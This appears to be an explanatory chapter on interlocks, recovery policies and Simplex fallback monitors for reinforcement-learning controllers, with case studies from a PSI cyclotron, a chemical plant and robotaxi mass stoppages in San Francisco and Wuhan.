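Haj Tahar, Joho and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to tune a cyclotron at the Paul Scherrer Institut (PSI) in Switzerland, as reported in *First Experimental Demonstration of Reinforcement Learning-Based Tuning on the PSI Injector 2*. The cyclotron is a large machine that accelerates protons along a widening spiral. About every ten seconds, the policy set twelve small correction coils, the main coil current and one accelerating voltage. Its task was to keep the protons in step with the accelerating field and lose as few as possible. The researchers trained it with a weak beam of 20 microamps so that a mistake would make little of the equipment radioactive.

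An extra layer of interlocks supplemented the facility's standard protection systems. It acted if a phase measurement became invalid, if beam losses passed a threshold, or if the extracted current differed from its normal value by more than 20%. The layer first returned the machine to the last valid settings, with a small random change so that it wouldn't oscillate around the same point. If that failed, the layer took control away from the policy and held the machine in a safe mode until the current had been stable for at least 40 seconds. It also logged the time, type and cause of each event.

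The added layer released itself rather than staying latched until someone reset it manually. It seems to have been meant to catch the policy's mistakes early, with the facility's own protection still in place as a backup. The researchers also scanned the two most powerful settings by hand beforehand and limited the policy's range to leave a margin before the interlocks would trip.

The trial covered five configurations, which differ in how many turns the protons make before they leave the machine:

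| Turns | Time to a stable policy | Interlocks in training | Of these, after the policy was stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 4.0 hours | 21 | 3 |
| 73 | 2.3 hours | 12 | 0 |
| 74 | 5.8 hours | 51 | 3 |
| 89 | 0.9 hours | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | 2.1 hours | 4 | 1 |

The 74-turn run is the most useful for thinking about updates. It began with the policy that had just worked at 73 turns, yet it caused more interlocks than the other four runs together. The interlocks came at about eight an hour until the policy was stable, and 1.5 an hour afterwards. Human operators had triggered only three interlocks when they made the same change, but they had a different job and knew the machine well.

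On three nights, the trained policies ran the cyclotron without triggering an interlock. If each run lasted the planned twelve hours, this shows with 95% confidence only that the interlock rate was below about one every twelve hours. During the 74-turn night, beam losses rose slowly but stayed below the interlock thresholds, so a record of interlocks alone would not show the rise. Half an hour of retraining the next day brought the losses back down.

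The policy also worked at up to 800 microamps without retraining, restoring the beam in at most five steps. Haj Tahar and colleagues report no interlocks in these tests, but they also say the random starting settings sometimes triggered an interlock before the policy could act, so they narrowed the range of settings and reduced the size of each step.

The reward included a large penalty each time an interlock tripped, so the policy learned to avoid tripping them. Safe interruptibility is meant to prevent this kind of learning. The penalty seems reasonable here because most of the interlocks responded to lost or unstable beam, which the operators wanted to avoid anyway. It is less justified for an invalid phase reading, which may only mean that a sensor has failed.

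### SafeExplorer

Some robots can't simply stop when something goes wrong, so a recovery policy takes over, steadies the robot and hands control back. This distorts learning in a different way, because a standard algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) treats every action as the main policy's choice. If a walking robot tips, the recovery policy steadies it, and the robot goes on to score well, the algorithm credits the main policy with the rescue.

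The usual correction reweights each action by how likely the main policy was to choose it compared with the policy that did. But a recovery policy that always gives the same answer in the same situation has no spread of probabilities to compare with, so the ratio is undefined. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the recovery actions out of the policy update instead:

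gradient = average of [ Σ 1{s_t is in the safe region} × ∇ log π(a_t|s_t) × R ]

The sum runs over the steps of an attempt, and R is the attempt's total reward, including whatever happened during and after a recovery. The term 1{…} is 1 while the main policy is in control and 0 during a recovery. The sum can omit recovery steps without loss because the recovery policy is fixed, and changing the main policy's weights can't change the recovery policy's actions. SafeExplorer also calculates the value of a recovery from its outcome, and trains the main policy to imitate successful recoveries.

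Daneshmand and colleagues tested it on three simulated walking robots, with ten training runs each:

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction after counting falls while training the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

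The last column is the fairer one for a single project, though a recovery policy can serve several projects. A version that credited recovery actions to the main policy and lacked the other two additions had 3 to 11 times as many falls as SafeExplorer. The corrected gradient doesn't explain all of this difference. On HalfCheetah, the correction without the additions gave the lowest reward of any version tested.

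Daneshmand and colleagues optimise the robot's performance with its recovery policy available, whereas safe interruptibility aims for a policy that acts as if it will never be interrupted. A robot trained their way can therefore come to depend on the recovery policy. They tested for this by switching the recovery policy off after training. The Ant did well without it, but the Go1 earned less reward. When the recovery policy was available, the Go1 still used it in about 5% of steps. An engineer could run the same test on the robot arm in a simulator by removing the relay and counting collisions.

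The recovery policy also has to be good. On a fourth robot, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as PPO without a recovery policy.

### A chemical plant

Learned control has also reached industry. Yokogawa (2023) and the operator ENEOS Materials jointly announced that a Japanese chemical plant had formally adopted a reinforcement-learning controller for a distillation column. The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored. The controller first ran the column for 35 days, and the companies adopted it after almost a year of testing. It operates two valves and remains in routine use, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*.

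This is good evidence that a learned controller can run a continuous process for a long time, but weaker evidence of how often such a controller would need an interlock. Even 35 days with no demands on the interlock would show with 95% confidence only that demands arose less than about once every 280 hours, or 31 times a year. A whole year without demands would lower the figure to three a year, which is still above HSE's limit for a low-demand system. To use such a record in a safety argument, a plant would need to know how often its trips acted and how close the process came to the trip limits.

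### What an update changes

A new policy can affect the relay's dangerous failure rate only through wear. But it may change the rate and mix of demands, as happened in the driving simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, where more training could make the whole car less safe.

A trip log can hide this. Suppose the old policy causes 40 overspeed trips a year and throws a casting at somebody once in 50 years, and nothing protects against thrown castings. An update cuts trips to 10 a year but doubles the rate of thrown castings. With the yearly-tested relay from the last section, accidents still rise from about 0.028 to 0.048 a year. The factory therefore has to separately recheck the hazards that have no barrier.

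Smaller updates may reduce failures. *SLowRL* (Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues, 2026) adapted a trained policy for a four-legged robot by freezing its weights and training only a small correction on top. For trotting, retraining all the weights averaged 14.25 failures per run, or 7.5 with a recovery policy, while the small correction with a recovery policy had none. These results come from four runs, and a small change to the weights can still change behaviour a lot in some situations, so smaller updates still need testing.

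### What to log and when to revalidate

The obvious measure is trips per operating hour, but trips accumulate slowly. Suppose the old policy trips once every 100 hours and the new one twice as often. If the factory investigates whenever it sees 17 or more trips in 1,000 hours, it has about a 78% chance of catching the new policy and a 3% chance of raising a false alarm about the old one. Ten arms running continuously reach 1,000 hours in just over four days.

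Counting the cycles that come near the threshold gives an earlier warning than counting trips. The policy that aimed for 1.31 m/s exceeds 1.4 m/s in about 37 cycles per eight-hour shift. If an update makes it aim 0.03 m/s higher, trips become about nine times as frequent, but nearly half of all shifts would still have none. Cycles above 1.4 m/s rise to about 117 per shift, which is easy to notice on the first day. A log of these cycles would also show a slow drift like the one at PSI.

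The factory should also record the cause of each trip, the policy version, the last few seconds of sensor data and any changes made before the reset. If 12 of 40 resets are followed within an hour by another trip with the same cause, the recurrence probability ρ from the section on latches is about 0.3. If a cause returns after an update meant to fix it, that is a good reason to go back to the previous policy. The relay itself should count the trips, just as it should count the resets.

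The policy needs revalidation after any change to its weights, the software that processes the camera images, the kind of casting or the operating point. An unchanged policy can still fail on a new kind of casting or at a different operating point, as the 73-turn policy did at 74 turns. A sensible order is to run the policy in a simulator with the relay removed, then replay the situations that caused earlier trips, and then run one arm in an empty cell. The relay's reliability calculation and the curtain's position can stay as they are unless the new policy adds significant wear or moves the arm faster than the engineer assumed.

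If a policy keeps learning on the factory floor, there is no obvious point at which to do any of this. At PSI, the researchers switched learning off before leaving the policy to run overnight, and retrained it during the day. A factory can likewise collect data while the weights stay fixed, retrain away from the machine, and treat the result as a new version.

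## When stopping is not safe

The relay can stop the robot arm at any moment because the arm is harmless once its brakes have clamped it. A delivery drone in mid-air has no such safe stopped state. If a relay cuts the power to its rotors, the drone falls and may hit someone below. A trip bounds harm only if the machine has a safe state and can still reach it from the state the controller has put it in.

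The second condition can fail even when the first holds. A light aircraft is safe when parked on a runway. With its engine off, it might glide ten metres forward for every metre it descends, so from 1,000 metres it can reach a runway up to about 10 km away. If a learned controller has taken it down to 300 metres over a city, with the nearest runway 5 km away, cutting the engine causes a crash. Cutting it a few minutes earlier might have hurt nobody.

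### Machines that need power to stay safe

A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its joints. If it is modelled as a rigid pole with its weight one metre above the ankles and is leaning by 2° when the motors lose power, it passes 30° about 1.1 seconds later. Limp knees would bring it down sooner. It is safer for the robot to kneel under power before switching off, but this requires a working controller. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay stable, but in 2025 it was still a working draft. Until ISO publishes it, manufacturers have to make much of the safety case for a humanoid's fallback themselves.

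A car can stop without falling over, but where it stops matters. Developers of automated vehicles use the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the definition needs a minimum requirement, and that a car that pauses in an active lane in a way a human driver would not arguably doesn't meet the standard for driving without human backup. A simple relay can't distinguish that situation from the one the Cruise taxi described earlier was in, where the car should have stayed put because a person was underneath it.

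Stopping a medical device may be safe only for a while. Switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but over several hours the patient's blood sugar can rise dangerously. If a ventilator stops, the patient may have only minutes, so the safe response has to include another way to breathe.

On a power grid, a stop that protects one machine can endanger the others. Suppose ten generators each supply 85 megawatts, and each trips if its load exceeds 100. If one trips, the other nine have to supply about 94 megawatts each. If a second trips, the remaining eight have to supply about 106 megawatts each, so they trip too. The whole region loses power even though every interlock worked correctly. Disconnecting 60 megawatts of customer demand after the second trip would have kept the eight running at just under 99 megawatts each.

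### The Simplex architecture

Engineers often handle machines that cannot safely stop with the Simplex architecture, in which a learned controller runs the machine until a monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback controller. The switching rule depends on what the fallback can still do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) puts a Simplex layer at the bottom of its proposed structure for machines that use large, general-purpose networks.

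The switching rule rests on the recoverable region, which is the set of situations from which the fallback can keep the machine safe. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as the largest set R that contains no unsafe situation and satisfies

if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R

Here, s is the current situation, β(s) is the fallback's command, and f gives the situation one time step later. If the fallback takes over while the machine is in R, every command it gives keeps the machine in R.

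Phan and colleagues give the example of a rover whose fallback simply brakes as hard as it can. Its recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance in which the rover can stop before the nearest obstacle. Suppose the rover is moving at 4 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s², so that it needs 2 metres to stop. The monitor checks each command before the rover carries it out for the next tenth of a second:

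| Distance to obstacle now | Learned controller's command | Distance left after 0.1 s | Distance needed to stop | Monitor's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 m | Hold speed | 2.20 m | 2.00 m | Allow |
| 2.6 m | Accelerate at 4 m/s² | 2.18 m | 2.42 m | Switch to fallback |
| 2.3 m | Hold speed | 1.90 m | 2.00 m | Switch to fallback |

In the last row, the rover could stop in time if it braked now, but not if it braked a tenth of a second later. The monitor therefore has to switch to the fallback while the machine is still inside the recoverable region. If the monitor switched only when the rover was 1 metre from the obstacle, the rover would hit it at about 2.8 m/s, even with a perfect fallback.

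The first two rows show why the monitor should check the command as well as the situation. Phan and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The monitor can (1) simulate one time step, (2) calculate every situation the machine could reach in that step, or (3) shrink the region by the most the machine could change in one step and switch whenever the machine leaves the smaller region. The third method is the simplest and doesn't depend on the particular command, but it sometimes interrupts a controller that was about to slow down anyway.

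### What the fallback needs

The relay on the robot arm only has to compare a speed with a limit and open two contactors. A fallback that lands an aircraft needs to know the aircraft's position, height and speed, the wind, and where the runways are. It also needs a computer, working actuators and enough energy to land. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that some of Waymo's driverless taxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco on 4 July 2026. A fallback can't park a car with an empty battery, so the monitor has to treat remaining charge as part of the recoverable region.

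These needs make it harder to keep the fallback separate from the learned controller. Two full sets of cameras and laser scanners are expensive, but if the controllers share one set, dirt on a lens can give both bad data. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state of the machine, and they note that reconstructing missing parts of that state is prone to error. In a balancing robot, the controllers usually share the motors too, because adding a second pair of legs is impractical.

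The verification also depends on a model of the machine. If the rover brakes at only 2 m/s² on a wet floor, it needs 4 metres to stop instead of 2, and a proof that assumes a dry floor does not apply. Mechanical trips also depend on assumptions about braking, but a fallback that has to keep a machine flying or walking depends on many more assumptions.

Finally, the fallback has to keep working after it takes over. Suppose its computer fails on average once every 10,000 hours and the nearest suitable airport is two hours away. The probability that it fails on the way there is about 0.0002, in addition to the chance that it was already broken. A relay avoids most of this risk because the arm is safe as soon as it stops.

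An interlock can still be useful as a backup to the fallback. On a humanoid, a hardware timer could cut the power three seconds after the monitor switches to the fallback, whether or not the robot has finished kneeling. In the worst case the robot would fall, but it couldn't keep moving its arms for longer than three seconds. This probably makes sense where people nearby can move away quickly, but much less sense beside a hospital bed.

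Alternatives to switching include safety filters, which change a dangerous command as little as possible, and blending, which gradually shifts weight from the learned controller to the fallback. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, point out problems with both. Near the edge of the safe region, a filter can switch on and off rapidly and wear out the actuators, and for some machines its calculation may not finish in time. With blending, the two controllers' commands can cancel each other out, and it is hard to prove that every mixture is safe. Simplex is easier to analyse because only one controller is in control at a time.

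### Handing control back

In the traditional Simplex design, the fallback stays in control permanently once it takes over. This latching suits an aircraft that can land and wait for an engineer, but it works less well for a rover whose fallback can only brake, because the rover would never reach its destination.

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues automatically returns control to the learned controller. While the fallback runs the machine, the learned controller keeps training by proposing commands that the machine doesn't carry out. At each step, a simulator computes where the proposed command would have taken the machine. If the machine would have left the recoverable region, the training algorithm gives the learned controller a large penalty. Otherwise, it gives a reward for performance.

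An experiment with a simulated balancing pole supports penalising unrecoverable commands during training. Phan and colleagues trained policies with two standard algorithms for a million time steps each. In one version, they replaced each unrecoverable command with the fallback's command and trained the policy on the replacement. In the other, they penalised the policy's own command and ended the attempt safely. They tested the policies from 1,000 random starting positions. With either algorithm, the policies trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable command in every test, and the penalised policies never did. The policies trained on replacements had probably never learned that their own commands were bad, because the training data contained only the corrected ones.

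Before returning control to the retrained controller, the monitor can either simulate it for a number of steps to check that no new switch would occur, or wait until the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. Phan and colleagues used simulation for an artificial pancreas and the distance check for a rover. They say the choice doesn't affect safety, because the monitor can always switch to the fallback again.

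This is right only if the monitor never makes a mistake. Otherwise, automatic returns add risk in the same way as automatic relay resets. The simulation should reduce repeated errors, but only if it reproduces their cause. If glare on a camera made the rover swerve, a simulator that models only the rover's position and speed will show the controller driving well.

Retraining during operation also puts an untested policy in charge, so the earlier advice to retrain away from the machine applies here too. Returning automatically to an unchanged controller is reasonable when the cause of the switch to the fallback is clearly temporary, such as a gust of wind, and staying in the fallback has a real disadvantage. As with the relay, a counter could allow two returns in an hour. After the next switch, the machine would finish its journey under the fallback and wait for a person.

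### Recoverable regions that change with conditions

If the rover's designer doesn't know whether the floor will be wet, they have to base a fixed recoverable region on a wet floor. At 4 m/s, the monitor then interrupts the learned controller 4 metres from an obstacle, even on a dry floor where 2 metres would be enough. Calculating an exact region while the rover is running would avoid this, but the calculation can take too long for the monitor to act in time.

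Before the machine runs, Jäger and colleagues prove that the fallback is stable within a core region, then add surrounding situations from which it can safely reach that core. They do this separately for different ranges of conditions. While the machine runs, the monitor combines the stored results that fit the current conditions into one region. It can also choose between several fallback controllers, for example to recover faster.

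The tests used a wheeled robot that follows a path, with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. They ran first in two kinds of simulation and then on real hardware. The robot stayed safe when faults were deliberately introduced. The monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which was less than a tenth of the time between commands. A designer has to allow for the worst case, almost 150 times the average, but the result suggests that a monitor can use a region suited to current conditions without much computing power.

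The method requires the monitor to recognise those conditions correctly. If the rover's sensors read a wet floor as dry, the monitor uses a region that is too large, and the rover may hit the obstacle. A fixed region based on the wet floor would prevent this. The performance gain therefore has to justify the risk of error in an additional measurement.

### San Francisco, December 2025

A stop that is safe for one machine may not be safe when many machines stop at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also asked the company's remote staff for confirmation. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike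 in requests created a backlog, and the delays added to the congestion.

ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reported that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this figure appears to count stoppages rather than vehicles. Jacobs's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts the whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800, so if both figures are right, some taxis must have stopped more than once.

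After the blackout stopped the taxis, people had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA. At least three taxis directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout.

The taxis also took up emergency workers' time. Dispatchers called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Meanwhile, calls to the city's emergency number rose by 40%, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's co-chief executive that a taxi was blocking a fire truck. The company paused its service at 6 p.m., as Mass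 Transit's *CA* (2026) recounts.

The confirmation request, like the manual reset on the robot arm, makes the machine wait for a person. This works well when one taxi stops, but when hundreds stop, the people who release them become a shared bottleneck, even if each taxi's hardware is separate.

### Wuhan, March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan. A traffic police officer cited by Reuters (2026) said at least 100 were affected. Fewer cars may have stopped than in San Francisco, but some of those in Wuhan stood in fast traffic. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Newswav) reports that some passengers were afraid to get out in the middle lane of a ring road with vehicles passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in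 Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of taxis that other vehicles had hit from behind.

Police blamed a "system failure" when Baidu's robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the suspected failure triggered safety stops. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports that the taxis stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and that one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Baidu had not published the cause by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the lost connection is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

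If that account is correct, the taxis stopped when they lost messages, just as the relay stops the arm. Stopping the arm causes only a nuisance trip, but stopping a car on a ring road leaves it in front of fast traffic, and the failure of a shared server can stop every car at once. According to 凤凰网科技, a draft of a mandatory Chinese standard, completed in June 2026, requires an automated vehicle to handle unstable communications or a loss of remote help with its own onboard system.

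China suspended new licences for driverless vehicles after the outage, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisations had resumed by July.

### How safe stops add up

A taxi fleet can come to a halt when its cars request help faster than remote assistants can answer. Suppose a company has 800 taxis and 20 remote assistants, and each request takes five minutes, so the assistants can answer 240 an hour. On an ordinary day, each taxi sends one request per ten hours of driving, which comes to 80 an hour if every taxi is driving. A blackout raises this to one request per hour of driving, or 800 an hour, more than three times what the assistants can answer.

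At first, 800 requests an hour arrive and the assistants answer 240. After an hour, about 350 taxis are standing in the road. Stopped taxis don't send new requests, so the numbers settle once 240 taxis are moving and 560 are stopped. Each request then takes more than two hours to clear. (The real figures could be better or worse, since Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote operators it had for each vehicle.)

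| Taxis on the road | Requests per hour of driving | Taxis moving | Taxis stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.1 | about 795 | about 5 |
| 800 | 1 | 240 | 560 |
| 800 | 0.25 | about 780 | about 20 |
| 200 | 1 | about 185 | about 15 |

In the last row, withdrawing 600 taxis early leaves almost as many moving as keeping all 800 in service, with about 15 in the way instead of 560. The calculation ignores how stopped taxis affect each other. In San Francisco, some stopped taxis blocked other robotaxis, and Smith points out that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays escalate beyond what the staff shortage would cause.

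The harm can also grow faster than the number of stopped taxis. Suppose a street has two lanes, and an ambulance can get past if either is free. If each lane has a 1% chance of containing a stopped taxi at a given point, both are blocked one time in 10,000. With twenty times as many stopped taxis, both are blocked one time in 25. An ambulance that passes 30 such points has about a 0.3% chance of meeting a complete blockage in the first case and about 71% in the second.

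This assumes that the taxis stop independently, but in practice they cluster. According to GSMinfo, six blocked a junction at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. Clustering leaves more streets clear but makes it more likely that an affected street is fully blocked. An engineer who judged each stop separately would miss this, because no single taxi blocks both lanes.

### Stopping a fleet in stages

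Reducing how often the cars need help can avoid a mass stop. After the blackout, Waymo began giving its taxis information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. In the calculation above, cutting requests from one an hour to one every four hours would nearly eliminate the queue. But every taxi gets the same update, so if the information is wrong, many taxis could enter junctions unsafely at the same time.

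A company can also withdraw cars before conditions become unsafe. When heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). One taxi still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down. No one can know how many would have been stuck with the full fleet out, but fewer stranded cars are easier to tow.

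Sometimes stopping one kind of driving is enough. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction zone. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but kept its city service. The ban works like a latch on part of the service, since it lasts until Waymo shows the regulator that it has corrected the problem. Baidu also resumed only part of its service in Wuhan. FintecDaily reports that passengers could order taxis again in some outer districts from August, but not in the busy centre.

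When the whole fleet has to stop, the cars can leave the road in groups. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo eventually told its taxis to pull over and then brought them back to its depots in waves. This requires enough parking spaces and a plan for which cars to move first, because a car at the front of a queue has to leave before the cars behind it can. Smith warns that this may be difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

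Staging the withdrawal is a bad idea if the fault makes the cars dangerous to people nearby. Suppose 800 taxis have a fault that gives each a 1-in-100,000 chance of injuring someone per hour of driving. Withdrawing them steadily over an hour adds 400 hours of driving and 0.004 expected injuries, which may well be less than the harm from stopping all 800 at once. If the chance is 1 in 100, the same withdrawal adds four expected injuries, and the cars should stop at once, even if they block the streets. In either case, a car about to hit someone has to brake immediately, and no fleet-wide plan should delay it.

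A company needs to make this choice before an emergency, while there is still time to test it. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Philip Koopman said regulators should require proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, and robotics researcher Missy Cummings called for backup remote operations. An earthquake could cut the power, the phone network and the roads at once, so backup staff would help only if the cars could still contact them. An operator could test this on a quiet night by disconnecting ten cars from the network, then fifty, and checking whether each one parks out of the way without help.
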